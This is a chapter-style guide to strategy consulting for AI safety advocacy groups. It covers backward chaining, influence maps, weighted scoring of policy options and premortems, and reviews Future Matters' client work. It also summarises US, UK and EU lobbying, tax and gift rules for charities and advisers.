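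Consultants tend to find problems they know how to solve. In *International AI Safety & Ethics Network*, a proposal on the charity funding site Manifund, Future Matters argued that AI organisations were failing to coordinate and budgeted €300,000 to spend a year building them a network. Founders Pledge later reached a similar view and paid for Future Matters' standing groups, so the diagnosis was probably sound. But most clients don't get a second opinion, so they should at least ask their consultant what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

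### Working back from the outcome

Backward chaining is a way of choosing a goal by starting from the outcome. *Defusing AGI Danger*, an essay on AI safety research, describes it as finding a sub-goal that would achieve the main goal, then repeating this for the sub-goal until you reach a concrete action.

The California group wants the state to hear about a loss of control within a day, so someone who knows about the incident has to report it. That could be the company, if the law required it to report more kinds of incident, or an outside evaluator who works inside the company. It could also be an employee, if the law protected staff who give a warning before any harm occurs. Each possibility leads to a different policy. To create the reporting duty, the legislature would have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it. A legislator would first have to introduce the bill, and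 she would want to see draft wording and a list of likely opponents. The group can start on the wording this week, whereas if it had planned forwards from its own strengths, it would have started on the third report.

Future Matters' version of the method is to "start at the outcome, then find the conditions that force it". This is demanding because the conditions must be enough to produce the outcome, not just necessary for it. A bill needs an author, for example, but plenty of bills with authors die in committee. The planner has to keep asking what else would need to be true until failure would be surprising.

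General business consultancies use much the same technique. BTS's *Future-Back Thinking* (2025), a brochure for executives, has them ask, "What must be true for us to win in the future?" Unlike a company, which can usually tell whether it has won, a group that wants to prevent a catastrophe may never find out whether it succeeded. It therefore needs intermediate goals that it can observe, and it may start to pursue those for their own sake. Future Matters tells its strategists to focus on "ultimate outcomes, not proxies", but also to work "upstream", on the early questions that limit every later decision. The further upstream a group works, the more it has to rely on proxies, because the ultimate outcome is years away.

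Backward chaining works best when the goal is fairly near and only a few routes lead to it. Before the Second World War, Japan's navy planned for a single decisive battle against the American fleet, chose its ships accordingly, and left its merchant shipping poorly protected against submarines. An advocacy group can make the same mistake by organising all its work around one bill. It is safer to also do some work that helps on several routes, such as getting to know legislative aides.

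Money can also distort the choice of goal. Commons Library's *The Horizon of Possibility*, an account of how the campaign consultancy Tectonica plans, lists fundraising, concern for the organisation's brand and relationships with funders among the pressures that stop teams from working out what victory would look like. If a foundation offered the California group two years of funding to work on deepfakes, its staff could adopt a goal because it was funded, then work backwards from it to a logical plan. A consultant can ask whether the client would choose the same goal if the money came without conditions.

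Consultants have their own funders and opinions. Donors pay for much of Future Matters' free advice. Future Matters says its only policy positions on AI are that the world needs better protection from advanced AI and that civil society organisations are essential to this. In climate policy, however, it has promoted recommendations from its own research to EU officials. A client should ask whether a consultant is also promoting its own recommendations in the client's field.

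### Mapping who has influence

An influence map is a chart of who makes a decision, who influences them, and how the client can reach each person. The consultant starts with the people who have formal power. For the reporting duty, these include the governor and the chair of the committee that would hear the bill. The consultant then adds the people those officials listen to, and notes where each person stands and who on the client's side knows them. The California group has no contacts in the governor's office. Its best way to reach the office may be through a county emergency manager on its board, who used to work with someone who has contacts there.

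Job titles don't reliably show who has influence. In a Manifund proposal to advise officials directly, Future Matters planned to look inside government institutions for people whose colleagues regard them as authorities on an issue, and to connect AI safety with what those people already cared about. An outsider will often have to guess who these people are, so the client should correct the map of influence before using it. The client should then decide whom not to approach, because a team of five can keep up only so many relationships.

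Elections and job changes quickly make a map out of date. California's incoming governor will appoint his own staff, so a map from October 2026 could be wrong about the governor's office, which holds the veto. A leaked map can also embarrass the client, and a legislator who sees that it labels her "persuadable" is unlikely to remain open to persuasion.

### Comparing policy options

The California group now has three options and can pursue only one properly. Future Matters says it builds strategic plans on weighted factors, such as what the organisation is good at and what others in the field are doing. In weighted scoring, the client scores each option on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight that reflects the criterion's importance, and adds up the results.

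The numbers in this example are invented, and the scores run from 1 to 10. "Size of effect" is how much the policy would help if it became law, and "political chance" is how likely it is to become law. "Fit" is how well the work suits the group's skills and contacts, and "neglect" is high when few others are pushing for the same policy. The group first gives size of effect a weight of 4, political chance 3, fit 2 and neglect 1.

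| Option | Size of effect | Political chance | Fit | Neglect | Total with effect weighted 4 | Total with effect weighted 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in AI companies | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 55 | 73 |
| Wider duty to report incidents | 7 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 60 | 74 |
| Stronger whistleblower protection | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 63 | 71 |

The total for whistleblower protection is (4 × 4) + (3 × 8) + (2 × 8) + (1 × 7) = 63, which puts it first, but the ranking depends on how much weight the group gives to size of effect. If the group raises that weight from 4 to 5 and changes nothing else, whistleblower protection ties with the reporting duty. At 6, the reporting duty leads and whistleblower protection drops to last place. Above 6.5, the outside evaluators come first.

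This is useful because the staff may have thought they disagreed about whistleblowers when they actually disagreed about whether to take a modest, likely gain or gamble on a large one. The director has to make that choice, and a consultant can't calculate the answer for her. Scoring can also eliminate an option that does worse than another on every criterion, because it would lose with any set of weights. None of these three options can be eliminated this way.

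The totals look more exact than they are, because every score is a guess. One more point for political chance would tie the reporting duty with whistleblower protection at 63. Adding the scores is also questionable, since a law that never passes has no effect. If the group multiplies size of effect by political chance and ignores the other criteria, the reporting duty comes first with 35, ahead of whistleblower protection with 32 and outside evaluators with 27. The table also ranks the policies as alternatives, although a legislator could put two of them in the same bill.

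A scale of 1 to 10 also hides very large differences. Future Matters claims on its fundraising page that its research uncovers policy options that "can be 1000 times more impactful than baseline proposals". But the group's highest score for effect is only ten times its lowest, so an option a thousand times better could still lose to one that scores higher on fit and political chance. Either such differences are rarer than Future Matters suggests, or a table like this one is a poor way to find them.

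Weighted scoring is also easy to manipulate. A director who already has a favourite can adjust the weights until it wins, then show her board a consultant's table. Muehlhauser feared that consultancies in general might provide only "a façade of external justification" for what a manager already planned to do. The client can make manipulation harder by settling the weights before anyone scores the options and by having several people score them separately.

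### Planning the messages and meetings

Once the client has chosen, the consultant helps it decide what to say and to whom. The consultant usually writes a short sheet of messages for each audience and an ordered list of meetings, with what to ask for at each one. The California group might start with a friendly aide who will point out bad wording, and approach the governor's office only after it has found a legislator to introduce the bill. The client must decide what it is willing to say in public, because its name will be on the statement.

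Future Matters has trained advocates for press interviews and helped write opinion articles on AI. When open letters about AI suddenly attracted public interest, it wrote guides on how to make AI risk a normal topic of conversation and how to use moments when AI is in the news.

Consultants often write plans that are too big. If each meeting takes six hours of preparation, travel and follow-up, a plan with forty meetings takes 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work for one of the California group's five staff. A plan with twelve meetings would be better if the group actually held them. Future Matters' principle of "targetedness over scale" also supports smaller plans.

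Shared messages are harder to plan, as the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit showed. Kyle Gracey, an AI strategy consultant at Future Matters, reports that the firm and the now-defunct AI Safety Communications Centre brought together communications staff from American and European nonprofits before the summit to agree on key messages. In its proposal to advise officials, Future Matters described the result as "a robust shared set of key messages". In its proposal for a network, it cited the same summit as a failure, saying that coordination was minimal and that governments and large AI companies dominated the coverage. Both accounts could be true if a few safety groups agreed among themselves while the wider field did not. But in each proposal Future Matters gave the version that supported its request for money, so prospective clients have reason to be cautious about how consultants describe their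 track records.

### Asking how the plan could fail

In a premortem, people imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. The consultant turns the answers into a list of causes, each with an early sign and a response. The client decides what would make it change or abandon the plan.

Manifund asks applicants for a premortem, so two that Future Matters wrote for its own projects are public. When Future Matters proposed to advise officials directly, it predicted that it might not find interested officials, might not convince them, or might build relationships too slowly to help at important moments. Gracey later reported that the work had been harder than expected and that the project had not directly supported policymakers in the US, the UK or the EU. Gracey attributed this partly to lobbying rules, which were not in the premortem, and partly to growing demand from advocacy organisations,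 which Future Matters came to see as the better route.

Future Matters' premortem for the network was more useful. It covered partial success, such as a network limited to one region, and the risk that a bad attempt could damage relations between AI safety and AI ethics groups and leave the field worse off. It also set a threshold of roughly a dozen active member organisations by the end of the first year for the network to be worth turning into an independent body. Writing down a number like this beforehand makes it harder for people to redefine success later.

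Staff tend to blame outsiders in a premortem, particularly when their director is in the room. The California group's staff will readily imagine an industry campaign against their bill, but they are less likely to write down that their director could accept a bad amendment because she wants a victory before the next grant application.

Plans also commonly fail because events overtake them. Suppose a serious AI incident happens while the group is still preparing, and the wider reporting duty's score for political chance rises from 5 to 7. With the original weights, its total rises from 60 to 66, which puts it ahead of whistleblower protection. The group can prepare for such changes by testing its plan against several possible futures. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on planning for existential risks, points out that people can reason through each strategy directly when there are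 only a few scenarios, but need more complicated methods when there are many. For five people, three or four scenarios are probably enough.

### Handover and review

At the end, the consultant gives the client a plan that its staff can use on their own. The plan should name a person for each task. It should also explain the assumptions behind the advice, so that the staff can tell when the advice no longer applies and what to change, for example if a key legislator retires. The client's director has to give somebody the time and authority to carry out the plan, or it will not be used.

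In Future Matters' proposal to advise officials, each cycle of work ended with a debrief, meant to improve the chances at the next opportunity. Consultants need this at least as much as their clients do. Without it, they may never hear that an aide laughed at the main message or that the client ignored the influence map, and so give the next group the same advice. The debrief is also a good time to compare the scores and the premortem with what happened.

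### Three of Future Matters' clients

Gracey's progress update to donors on Manifund is the fullest public account of these engagements. Gracey had an obvious reason to choose projects that went well, but the update shows what clients asked for.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on international AI rules, was relaunching its US policy work and needed a campaign. EY's short profile *The Future Society* lists consulting among the nonprofit's own services, so it was not new to this kind of work. Future Matters advised it over four months and two contracts, researching and ranking possible campaigns. With that help, The Future Society chose to campaign for the US government to improve its ability to respond to catastrophic AI emergencies. Future Matters also helped it launch a second, related campaign for the EU AI Office, Congress and the US executive branch to agree on a protocol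 for quickly informing one another of an AI incident. The consultants then prepared The Future Society's staff for meetings with Republican and Democratic congressional offices.

The choice seems reasonable. The second campaign suited an organisation that already worked across borders, and a politician can want the government to be ready for an emergency without wanting to regulate AI companies. It is harder to say how neglected the subject was. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, covers much the same problem. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, credits The Future Society "and others" with beginning to identify the gap. Legislators had done less. *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026),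 an opinion article in The Progressive, complained that SB 53 and the RAISE Act were designed for ongoing oversight and that nobody had proposed legislation for an actual crisis. This is a little unfair to SB 53, which requires companies to report serious incidents to California's emergency services office, but a report does not give officials a plan for responding. When a client scores neglect, it should count the people asking the same officials for the same thing, because a topic can have plenty of papers but few people doing that.

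Future Matters has spent more than two years supporting AE Studio's work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. AE Studio is a technology company that says it moved its internal research from brain-computer interfaces to alignment around 2022. The consultants recommended policymakers for AE Studio to meet on its visits to Washington and explained how to get the meetings. They also suggested local AI advocacy organisations and made introductions. A company can be excellent at alignment research without knowing which congressional aide deals with research budgets, and learning this by trial and error would take a long time. AE Studio renewed the contract, which suggests that it found the help worth having, but the renewal does not prove that the help affected policy.

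The AI Policy Bulletin is a publication that aims to influence policymakers in the US, the UK and the EU. At the time of Gracey's update, Future Matters was helping it decide which policymakers to target and how to reach them, and was designing a framework for evaluating the publication's impact. Doing both at once makes sense, because a publication that starts measuring only after its outreach has begun cannot compare the results with what came before. Readers are easy to count, but a thousand new subscribers may not include any officials who work on AI. Its staff would learn more from recording whether officials on the target list write back, ask for a briefing or use an article in their work.

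### Other forms of the job

Some consultants are senior experts who advise an organisation they used to work for. Jaime Yassif stepped down at the end of 2025 as vice president of the biological programme at NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. She then gave the same team "senior counsel" as a consultant, according to NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, which now lists her as former staff and gives her affiliation as Technology Governance Solutions. She had previously overseen about $40 million in biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy and worked at the US Department of Defense. A former vice president needs very little time for scoping or diagnosis because she knows the programme, its staff and its history. But she may find it hard to criticise a strategy she helped to write, and the organisation learns less about how outsiders see it.

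Other consultants work for the paid advisory arm of a think tank. The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a nonprofit in Berlin, has advised governments, companies, foundations and international organisations for more than two decades. GPPi's *Consulting & Advisory Services* describes three lines of work: analysing geopolitical risks, running workshops and dialogues, and evaluating programmes for clients such as the World Food Program and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The institute puts all its profits into research. Clients get advice from people who have studied a subject for years, while the think tank earns money without applying for a grant. But it may later have to write about a government or company that has paid for its advice. GPPi calls its advice independent and unbiased, but clients will have to judge that for themselves.

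General management consultancies such as McKinsey and Deloitte can supply many trained people quickly. Their staff know how to interview a client, structure a problem and meet a deadline, and some of this experience carries over. Gracey, for example, oversaw nearly 100 projects for large companies before joining Future Matters. But these firms usually lack knowledge of the field. Muehlhauser thought that some services, such as accounting, did not need it, but that others depended on habits of reasoning and moral intuitions that were much more common inside effective altruism. He warned that consultancies from within the movement, like many others, might also cost a lot and provide little beyond generic advice and attractive slides. His preferred example of such a consultancy was Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that answers questions at the request of funders. It delivers an analysis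 and leaves the client to decide what to do with it, including which campaign to run.

### Hiring an outsider or adding a member of staff

Muehlhauser's main argument for consultancies was that an organisation's needs change. He often wanted a strong analyst for two months, but such a short job did not justify assessing hundreds of applications and interviewing about ten people. A consultancy would already have done over 90% of the vetting and training. It could also offer its staff permanent jobs, because demand from many clients is steadier than demand from any one. He guessed that he would hire a consultant for two to four months about twice a year.

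A consultant costs less than a full-time employee when the client needs only a little work. Future Matters' proposal to advise officials budgeted €250,000 for 18 months of a senior consultant's work, including management and overheads, or about €3,200 a week. At that rate, one day a week for four months would cost roughly €11,000. Future Matters' 2026 advertisement for a full-time strategist in the US offered a salary of $132,675 to $163,190, plus benefits. A consultant who worked full time for one client would therefore cost about as much as an employee.

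Outsiders have also seen how other groups handled the same problem, and they can tell a director that her goal is wrong without risking their careers. But they could still lose the next contract, which limits their independence. A client that wants a candid answer could agree at the start that the engagement will end with the advice.

The case for hiring staff instead of a consultant is that employees know the organization better and stay longer. Muehlhauser conceded that consultants might never understand a client's goals as well as an employee does, and that this could limit them to a fairly small set of services. Advocacy also depends on trust between particular people. Encode's relationship with Scott Wiener's office lasted through two bills and a veto, and a consultant on a four-month contract could not have built it. If a consultant holds the meetings, the aides get to know the consultant,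 and the client loses those contacts when the contract ends. An employee is also available when a committee amends the bill without warning.

So the California group should probably hire an outsider to help it choose between its three policies, since it may not face that choice again for years, and use its next permanent salary for someone who meets aides. AE Studio's case is less clear. A need that lasts more than two years would normally justify hiring an employee, but a technology company that visits Washington only occasionally may not have enough work there to keep one busy.

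## Advising governments, and what lobbying law allows

Strategy consultants in AI safety mostly advise organisations that try to persuade governments. Future Matters also tried to advise officials directly. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it asked donors to fund a senior consultant who would help officials prepare AI summits and laws at no charge. The project did not reach the officials it was meant for, partly because of lobbying rules.

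### The plan to help officials

In its proposal on Manifund, Future Matters argued that a few overworked people make decisions that set the course of a whole policy field. New government units for AI are typically small, and their staff often know policymaking or AI but not both. The important moments are also short. Future Matters cited the preparation of the UK's AI Safety Summit and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and thought that a little more planning time or one more ally could change the result. Officials want this kind of help, but governments take so long to hire outside consultants that the help tends to arrive too late.

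The work would have gone through four phases for each event. The consultant would first look for promising summits, laws and budget decisions, choose two or three a year, and get to know insiders who cared about AI safety. Preparation would come next, such as working out which colleagues could become allies. During the negotiations, the consultant would be available for short individual calls, quick background research and simulations of the next round. The last phase would be a debrief.

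Of the €250,000 budget for 18 months, €200,000 was for the consultant, €20,000 for a fifth of the managing director's time, and €30,000 for overheads. Gracey's Manifund account lists one donation to the project, of 20,000. The entry gives no currency, though the account's balances are in dollars. Whether in dollars or euros, the donation was less than a tenth of the budget and would have paid for about six weeks of the planned work.

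Gracey's progress update acknowledged that no policymakers in the US, the UK or the EU had received direct support. It attributed this to the growth of work for advocacy organisations and to "some limitations" from lobbying regulations, which it did not specify. Lack of money was probably a third reason, since six weeks' pay would not cover following two or three negotiations a year.

Gracey argued that the consulting had still helped policymakers indirectly, through clients such as The Future Society. But one example in the update, the meetings of communications staff before the UK summit, can hardly be a result of the project, because the proposal had already cited that work as part of Future Matters' track record.

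The Canadian AI research institute Mila also runs a programme, *AI Insights for Policymakers*, that brings policymakers together with scientists, because policymakers have limited access to technical expertise and hear many competing claims from people with vested interests. Mila offers knowledge about AI, while Future Matters offered help with winning, which is more useful to an official in the middle of a negotiation but also harder to justify. Governments hire consultants slowly partly because they have to compare bids and check for conflicts of interest. A consultant who is free to the government but paid by donors with views on AI avoids those checks, and the official's colleagues might reasonably ask whom the consultant is working for.

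### Two American definitions of lobbying

The following explanation of the rules is not legal advice. An organisation with a real case needs a lawyer in the country concerned, especially since thresholds change.

American federal tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires some lobbyists to register and report their work. The two laws define lobbying differently, so the same meeting can count as lobbying under one but not the other.

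Most American research and advocacy nonprofits take one of two legal forms, named after paragraphs of the tax code. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024), a guide for Congress, explains the difference. A 501(c)(3) organisation, the usual form for a charity, may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not campaign for or against candidates. A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation may lobby without limit. It may also take part in election campaigns, as long as this and any other work outside its exempt purpose are not its primary activity.

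A 501(c)(4) can therefore spend its whole budget on one bill. But its donors generally can't deduct their gifts from their taxable income. It may also have to tell its members what share of their dues goes to lobbying, or pay a tax instead, according to the IRS, the federal tax agency. Many advocates run two organisations, a charity for research and education and a 501(c)(4) for most of the lobbying. They have to set up the 501(c)(4) early, because a charity that loses its status through too much lobbying cannot then become one.

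Private foundations face a stricter rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), money that a foundation spends trying to influence legislation is, with some exceptions, a "taxable expenditure". A foundation can still give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. This helps explain why funders often prefer to pay for research or an organisation's running costs.

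### What counts as lobbying for a charity

For tax purposes, lobbying means trying to influence legislation. Legislation includes bills and resolutions in Congress, state legislatures and local councils, as well as referendums. The IRS also includes votes to confirm appointees, but excludes actions by executive, judicial and administrative bodies. A charity can therefore press a regulator to write strict rules without using any of its lobbying allowance.

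The eCFR regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* divides lobbying into two kinds. Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator, a legislator's employee or another official who helps to shape legislation. It must refer to specific legislation and express a view on it. Grassroots lobbying is a communication with the public that meets the same two conditions and also encourages people to act.

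The table sorts six common tasks, following the official examples where they fit. It applies to an American charity that has chosen the spending test described below.

| Task | Is it lobbying? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to a senator to ask for her vote on an AI incident bill | Yes, direct | The letter takes a side on a specific bill |
| Emailing the public to ask them to phone senators about the bill | Yes, grassroots | The email takes a side and asks people to act |
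| Praising the bill in a newsletter without asking readers to do anything | No | Grassroots lobbying requires encouragement to act |
| Sending a committee testimony against a bill on the charity's own initiative | Yes, direct | The testimony takes a side, and the committee did not request it |
| Sending an agency draft rules for carrying out a law that has already passed | No | Agency rules are not legislation |
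| Giving a legislator a paper on AI incidents that takes no view on any bill or proposal | No | The paper does not address specific legislation |

The newsletter is the easiest of these to get wrong. Printing a legislator's phone number or naming the undecided senators counts as encouraging people to act. Special rules also cover paid mass-media advertising about well-known bills. If the charity asks only its own members to contact legislators, the cost counts as direct lobbying, which has a higher limit.

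Think tanks rely on an exception for nonpartisan analysis, study or research. Such a study may take a position on a bill if it gives readers enough facts to form their own opinion and does not directly urge them to contact legislators. A charity can lose this protection depending on how it later uses the work. In one official example, an organisation gives 50 people a report that takes a position on a bill but is not a nonpartisan study. Two months later it sends the report to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to write to their senators. Unless other facts point the other way, the costs of preparing the report and the letter then both count as grassroots lobbying. Only costs from the previous six months count, and a charity can usually avoid the problem by first distributing a report widely without the appeal.

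Another exception covers technical advice, but only when a government body, committee or subcommittee has asked for it in writing. A request from one legislator's aide does not qualify. Future Matters' proposal describes how the organisation connected a client with a congressional staffer to discuss more public money for technical AI safety research. The client was then invited to submit a legislative proposal, which Future Matters helped to research. If the client was an American charity and the invitation came only from that staffer, the client should probably have recorded the cost as direct lobbying. The lobbying would have been legal, but it would have used part of the client's lobbying allowance.

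The tax regulations also count a treaty that needs the Senate's approval as legislation, from the time American negotiators begin discussing it with other countries. A campaign for a binding treaty on AI "red lines" could therefore become lobbying partway through, whereas a campaign for a summit declaration would not.

### How much a charity may spend

By default, a charity must not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities, a phrase that has no numerical definition. Tax officials consider how much money and time the charity spends on lobbying, including volunteers' time. According to the IRS, a charity that loses its exemption under this test can owe 5% of its lobbying spending for the year, and managers who knowingly agreed to the spending can owe another 5%.

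Most charities can replace this vague test with a formula by making what tax lawyers call the 501(h) election. They file a short form, and can do so at any time during the year in which they want the election to apply. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the formula, which allows a charity to spend the following amounts on lobbying:

- 20% of the first $500,000 that it spends on its charitable purposes
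- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of anything above $1.5 million, up to a total allowance of $1 million

For a charity that spends $2 million a year, the first three steps give $100,000, $75,000 and $50,000. The last $500,000 adds 5%, or $25,000, so the charity may spend $250,000 on lobbying. Under section 4911 of the *Internal Revenue Code*, it may spend all of this on direct lobbying, but no more than a quarter, or $62,500, on grassroots lobbying, such as asking the public to phone Congress.

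If the charity spends $240,000 on lobbying in one year, including $80,000 on grassroots lobbying, its total is within the limit but its grassroots spending is $17,500 too high. It pays a 25% tax on the excess, or $4,375. If it exceeds both limits, it pays tax only on the larger excess. It risks losing its exemption only if it spends more than 150% of either limit over a four-year period.

The formula lets small organisations spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying than large ones. A charity with a budget of $500,000 may spend 20% and the one in the example 12.5%, but a charity with $50 million may spend only 2%. Only money counts, so unpaid volunteers can make calls without using much of the allowance. Spending on preparation counts, including research and drafting for a lobbying letter, and so would the part of a strategy consultant's fee that paid for writing the letter.

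### Registering as a lobbyist

The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers federal lobbying, including lobbying of the executive branch. A White House adviser is a "covered official", so asking her to change the American position at an AI summit is a lobbying contact even though no bill is involved. Most career civil servants are not covered, so Future Matters could have advised a career scientist at a federal agency with little concern about registration. The same advice to a political appointee might have counted as a lobbying contact.

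The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains who has to register. A lobbyist is someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact for a client, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three months. These activities include research and planning for the contacts. An organisation that employs a lobbyist must register if its lobbying expenses exceed $16,000 in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. Both have 45 days to register. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, uses the same thresholds.

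A strategy consultant can support a client's lobbying without becoming a lobbyist. In one of the guidance's examples, a lawyer spends 25% of his time for a client on lobbying activities but does not meet the definition because he never contacts an official. The same applies to a consultant who coaches a client for meetings on Capitol Hill but doesn't attend them. However, the client has to add the consultant's fee to its own lobbying expenses. For example, a client that employs a lobbyist, spends $10,000 in a quarter on its own lobbying and pays an outside firm $7,000 to support that lobbying has to register.

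Free work generally does not trigger registration, because an unpaid firm has no lobbying income from the client. But if an organisation pays its staff to press its own views on officials, their salaries count as an expense even when the officials pay nothing. Future Matters' project had a budget of about €42,000 a quarter, so it could have passed the $16,000 threshold if a large part of the work had involved lobbying covered officials in Washington.

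A coalition's lobbying registration must name any other organisation that gives more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and takes an active part in planning or supervising it. A funder that only donates does not have to be named under this rule, but one that also helps choose the lobbyists or set the legislative priorities does. There is an alternative for members and funders that the coalition already lists on its website.

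After registering, lobbyists report their clients, issues and income or expenses every quarter, and their political contributions twice a year. Someone who knowingly breaks the rules can face a civil fine of up to $200,000, and a knowing and corrupt violation can lead to five years in prison. Enforcement is weaker than these penalties suggest. According to GAO, prosecutors in Washington received 12,391 referrals about missing reports for 2016 to 2025, and lobbyists had filed the reports in only about 46% of these cases by December 2025. One full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals handle the work, with help from lawyers when needed. GAO found that most lobbyists who file can document what they report, but its audit does not cover people who should have registered and never did.

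States have their own lobbying laws. A group that lobbies only in Sacramento has to check California's, which cover registration and limit a lobbyist's gifts to an official to $10 a month.

### Gifts and free services

Free consulting can also break gift rules, because a service can count as a gift. Congress's rules bar registered lobbyists, and organisations that employ them, from giving members and their staff most gifts. Other people can usually give only items worth less than $50, with a total below $100 a year. Executive branch employees can generally accept no more than $20 at a time and $50 a year from someone who has business with their agency. The rules leave room for informational material, so an advocate can still send an office a report or brief its staff, but months of personal help from a senior consultant are much harder to fit within the rules.

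The Antideficiency Act also bars federal agencies from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies or where another law allows it. Agencies can sometimes accept unpaid help from a person who agrees in writing beforehand never to ask for payment, but an official cannot accept a consultant's help informally, even when a summit is a week away. Fellowships that place outsiders in government offices depend on their own special arrangements, which have also led to disputes about influence.

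### When foreign money or direction matters

A foreign foundation can fund American advocacy, but the money may have to be disclosed. According to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, a lobbying registration must name any foreign entity that owns at least 20% of the client, or that directs, controls or finances the client's activities "in whole or major part". As a rule of thumb, they treat 20% control or supervision as enough. The registration must also show any contribution of more than $5,000 that the entity makes towards the lobbying.

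The Foreign Agents Registration Act is stricter and applies to more than lobbying. It covers people who try to influence American policy or public opinion at the request, or under the direction or control, of a foreign "principal", which can be a government, political party, company, nonprofit or individual. An unconditional foreign grant does not by itself make an American group a foreign agent, but the risk grows if the grantmaker tells the group which senators to see and what to ask them for. Someone who represents a foreign nonprofit or company can often register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, but not for work on behalf of a foreign government or political party.

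A consultant from a German nonprofit who advised a British minister on negotiations with Washington would have to consider the laws of three countries. This problem seldom comes up in ordinary consulting, and it may be what Gracey meant by "limitations".

### Britain and the European Union

British charity law has no equivalent of the 501(h) formula. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, lets a charity campaign for a change in the law if this supports its charitable purpose. An organisation whose purpose is political cannot be a charity, and political activity must not become a charity's only continuing activity. Charities may never support a party or candidate. Trustees must judge how much campaigning is justified, which gives them more freedom than an American board but no spending limit they can rely on as safe. Before elections, separate spending rules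 can apply to campaigns that might reasonably seem intended to influence voters.

The British register of consultant lobbyists is narrow. Under the Transparency of Lobbying, Non-Party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014, a consultant must register before personally communicating with a minister or permanent secretary (the senior civil servant in a department) on behalf of a paying client. The rule applies to businesses registered for value added tax. An advocacy group's own staff do not have to register, and neither does a consultant who speaks only to members of parliament, ministers' political advisers or junior officials. A strategist who writes the plan and sends the client to the meeting does not have to register either. Since July 2025, a separate scheme has required people to register political influence work they do at the direction of a foreign state.

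The EU Transparency Register is much wider, covering efforts by organisations such as companies, consultancies, think tanks and charities to influence policy, legislation or its implementation at the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Organising a conference or preparing a position paper can count, even if nobody meets an official. Replies to an EU institution's direct and specific request for facts, data or expertise do not count. Registration is voluntary in theory, but an unregistered organisation cannot normally meet a commissioner, a member of a commissioner's private office or a director-general, or get a long-term pass to the Parliament. Registered organisations follow a code of conduct and publish information about their clients and finances.

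EU member states still set their own charity law. Future Matters, for example, is subject to German law, and since 2022 Germany has had a lobbying register for contacts with the Bundestag and the federal government.

The EU's approach would cover most of what AI safety organisations do, including much that the British register does not. It would also have allowed a version of Future Matters' project, since a registered consultancy can advise officials and the public can see that it does.

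### Lawful ways to advise a government

Outsiders who want to help officials have several established routes, and most of them begin with the government asking.

Public consultations are open to anyone. An American agency that proposes a rule normally has to invite comments and consider the relevant ones before issuing the final version, and Britain and the EU consult on many proposals. A small organisation can respond with a few days' work, and a comment on an agency's rule does not count against a charity's lobbying allowance. Comments also give officials a written record to cite later. But the main choices have often been made by the time a consultation opens, and a good comment may be one of thousands.

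Testimony is better for an argument that must hold up under opponents' questions. A witness speaks in public and on the record, so legislators can see who she represents. The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not treat testimony to a congressional committee as a lobbying contact, but a charity's testimony for or against a bill still counts as lobbying under tax law unless the committee requested it in writing. A charity invited by telephone should therefore ask the committee for a written request.

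A written request for technical help comes closest to what Future Matters had in mind. The help can be quick, and the adviser can work on the actual text. Anthropic's "technical assistance" on SB 53 was help of this kind. A charity doing the same would qualify for the tax exception if a committee or an agency sent the request, but normally not if a single senator did. The written request is useful because it shows that the government wanted the help and which question it wanted answered.

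Advisory committees are slower and carry more authority. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires a federal agency that sets up a group of outside advisers to give the group a charter, balance its membership and open its meetings to the public. Governor Newsom's working group on AI, a state body with different rules, produced a report that gave SB 53 most of its political support. However, the government chooses the members, and a panel that has to represent every view may recommend only what everyone can accept.

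Governments can buy advice through contracts that define the work. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes a network of contractors that do research and analysis for federal agencies, the best known of which is RAND. Some are federally funded research centres that work with government over many years. Because the agency pays, the adviser has a clear duty to it. According to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, communications required by a contract are not lobbying contacts, but this exemption does not cover a contractor that uses its access to argue for a policy or a new contract. A 501(c)(4) that lobbies cannot receive federal grants or loans, so when a charity and a 501(c)(4) are related, the charity would normally be the one to seek public money.

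Slow procurement remains the main objection to contracts, and it was half of Future Matters' case for working without pay. Governments can reduce the delay by approving a few advisers in advance and calling on them when a summit or a bill suddenly needs attention. Officials would have to prepare before they know exactly what they will need, but this would solve the speed problem without leaving donors to decide which officials get help.

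A secondment puts the adviser inside government for longer. In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits, usually for up to two years, extendable by two more. The borrowed employee sees confidential drafts, learns how the agency makes decisions, and can stay to carry out the policy. 80,000 Hours considers carrying out policy a bigger bottleneck than finding good ideas. The employee must follow the agency's instructions and federal ethics rules, even when her home employer would prefer a different policy.

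## How the work differs in biosecurity

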